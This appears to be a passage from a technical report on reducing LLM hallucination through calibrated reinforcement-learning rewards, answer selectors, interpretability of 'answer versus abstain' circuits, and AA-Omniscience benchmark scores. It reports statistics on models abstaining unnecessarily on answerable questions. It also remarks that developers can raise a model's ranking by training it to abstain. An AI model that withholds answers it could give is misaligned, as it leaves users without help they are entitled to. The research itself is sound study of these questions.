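Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using the scoring rule exactly as Kalai and colleagues wrote it. Each prompt included a random threshold, and the reward used the penalty matching that threshold. This worked badly, as the model abstained at much the same rate whatever the threshold and often abstained even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

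They then had the model state its confidence p along with each answer. A separate rule could compare p with any threshold and withhold the answer if p was too low, so the model didn't need to understand thresholds at all. To reward honest reports, they averaged a rescaled version of the penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is

reward = 2p × c − p²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected reward is

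2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The expected score, q² − (p − q)², is highest when the model's stated confidence p equals its probability of being right, q. For a birthday that the model gets right 30% of the time, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, stating 0% earns nothing, and stating 100% loses 0.4. Because of the q² term, the model also scores higher when it is right more often, so it has no reason to give a bad answer and state near-zero confidence in it.

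Wu and colleagues compared the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without abstention on BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test. Abstention raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.806 for their small model and by 0.207 for GPT-5. They had trained the model only on mathematics, but they also tested it on SimpleQA. Its calibration error there was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its accuracy was much lower.

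This suggests that a model can learn to judge its own answers separately from learning more facts. However, a model that knows very little is easier to calibrate, because it can report low confidence on almost everything. For rare facts, the useful measure is how many correct answers remain after applying the confidence threshold, and calibration error doesn't show this.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version that marks individual claims as uncertain instead of withholding the whole reply. In an account of Holt's life, it could flag the date of birth and leave her school and career unmarked. Its gain on the same scale was smaller, at 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

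### Choosing which answers to show

The alternative to training the model is to leave it alone and train a second component to check its answers. Terven and colleagues compared both approaches using Qwen3-14B and questions from TriviaQA. Their four reinforcement learning setups rewarded the model for choosing well between a short answer and "I don't know". The checking approach had two versions:

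- A calibrated filter asks the original model whether its proposed answer is true. It compares the scores for "True" and "False" and converts the difference into a probability, using 500 questions with known answers.
- A learned selector uses a LoRA adapter trained on 8,000 pairs of questions and proposed answers, with labels for right and wrong. It goes through the same conversion afterwards.

In both versions, the system shows an answer only if the estimated probability exceeds the threshold t. The researchers tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used, and repeated the training three times. They also tested NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, without adjusting anything for it. The scores below are averages per question. A right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t points, which is the earlier rule multiplied by 1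 − t.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning setup | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
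| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer mistakes. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions. The selector's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the filter.

Even so, the selector withheld many answers. Per 100 TriviaQA questions, the original model gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones. With the selector, users received about 26 right answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones, so it removed nearly nine-tenths of the errors and about two-fifths of the right answers.

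On NQ-Open, every method scored below a system that always abstains. The selector still ranked answers better than the filter did, but an 85% confidence learned from trivia questions no longer corresponded to 85% accuracy. Similarly, if a developer calibrates a model on well-known facts, the same confidence threshold could produce a different error rate on obscure ones. Terven and colleagues don't report results by how common the facts are, so the size of this problem is unknown.

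The reported error rates are probably too high, because automatic grading required an exact match with a reference answer. In a check of 150 responses, a reviewer working with ChatGPT found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. The responses were not a random sample. Correcting them barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show that any setup was better than another. Part of the difficulty is that training, as in GRPO, compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question. If the model answers every time, the penalty lowers all the rewards equally and doesn't affect the comparison. For example, if a model gives eight wrong dates for Holt's birthday, all eight receive the same reward, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing. It can learn to abstain on that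 question only if it already does so occasionally.

### Circuits for answering and abstaining

Some researchers look for the parts of a model that produce "I don't know". In 2025, Anthropic described a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline factual questions by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this "can't answer" circuit and allow the model to answer. The model can make up an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the circuit but the model lacks the requested fact.

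This finding implies that suppressing memorization could lead a model to invent facts. If a method removed both Holt's name and her birthday, the default would stay on and the model would abstain. If it removed only the birthday, her name would still be familiar and the model might invent a date. The model might also decline to answer even if it had stored the date, because a name that appeared only once may not seem familiar. Nobody seems to have tested any of these cases after applying a suppression method.

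Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote its first token, the researchers compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for a token that would begin an expression of doubt. In 97.6% of cases, the difference between the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

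To find which parts of the model promote answering or abstaining, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and MLP layer. They trained the gates twice to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. Gates that stayed open despite the pressure to close marked parts that promote answering, while those that stayed closed despite the pressure to open marked parts that promote abstaining. Together these parts made up a median of 5.2% of the heads and layers.

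The parts that promote answering tended to come earlier in the model than those that promote abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Multiplying the output of the answering parts by ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstention, but multiplying the output of the abstaining parts by as much as 1,000 never eliminated unwarranted answers.

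Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the activity of these parts. Compared with the models' default tendency to answer or abstain, the classifier raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points, to 81.4%. It also cut the rate of unnecessary abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%, so the improvement did not come simply from making the models more cautious.

In Anthropic's account, the model abstains by default unless recognition overrides this, whereas Nguyen and colleagues find that a tendency to answer builds up first. The models and questions were different, so both may be right. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary information, and they excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. Rare facts such as Holt's birthday do have answers, so Anthropic's result is closer to the problem of keeping them.

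### Current results on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience measures accuracy and abstention separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who work at the testing company Artificial Analysis, built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The company has since released a harder version, and its page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures:

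- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the scoring rule at t = 0.5.

A hallucination rate of 11% means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 11% of the time and otherwise abstains or answers only in part. The rate is not the percentage of all the model's answers that are false.

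Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures are enough to work out the rest approximately:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
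| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable gives more right answers than Carbon but also far more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. At a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. Carbon's lower accuracy doesn't prove that it has stored fewer facts, because it may abstain on some questions whose answers it has stored.

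Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a similar figure for Carbon, but Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11%. Argon's net score is not among the three highest, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Developers who suppressed memorization could get a similar result by training a model to abstain on nearly everything it had forgotten, and only the accuracy figure would show the lost knowledge.

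Models have improved quickly on the combined measure. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) described the best models' net scores as only slightly above 0. The current version omits questions that had become too easy, so a score of 54 understates the improvement.

The incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticized have also begun to shift. According to Raschka, the latest version of Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company attributes Argon's higher score partly to fewer hallucinations. A developer can now improve a model's position in a prominent ranking by teaching it to abstain, although recalling facts still counts for twice as much.

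The published results are broken down by subject and programming language but not by how often each fact appears in training data, so they can't show whether the models that abstain most have stored the rare facts they don't give or never learned them. To find out, researchers could ask each question twice, once allowing the model to abstain and once telling it to give its best guess, and compare the results for common and rare facts. If the best guesses were right far more often than chance on questions where the model had abstained, it would have stored knowledge that it could give with a better abstention threshold.
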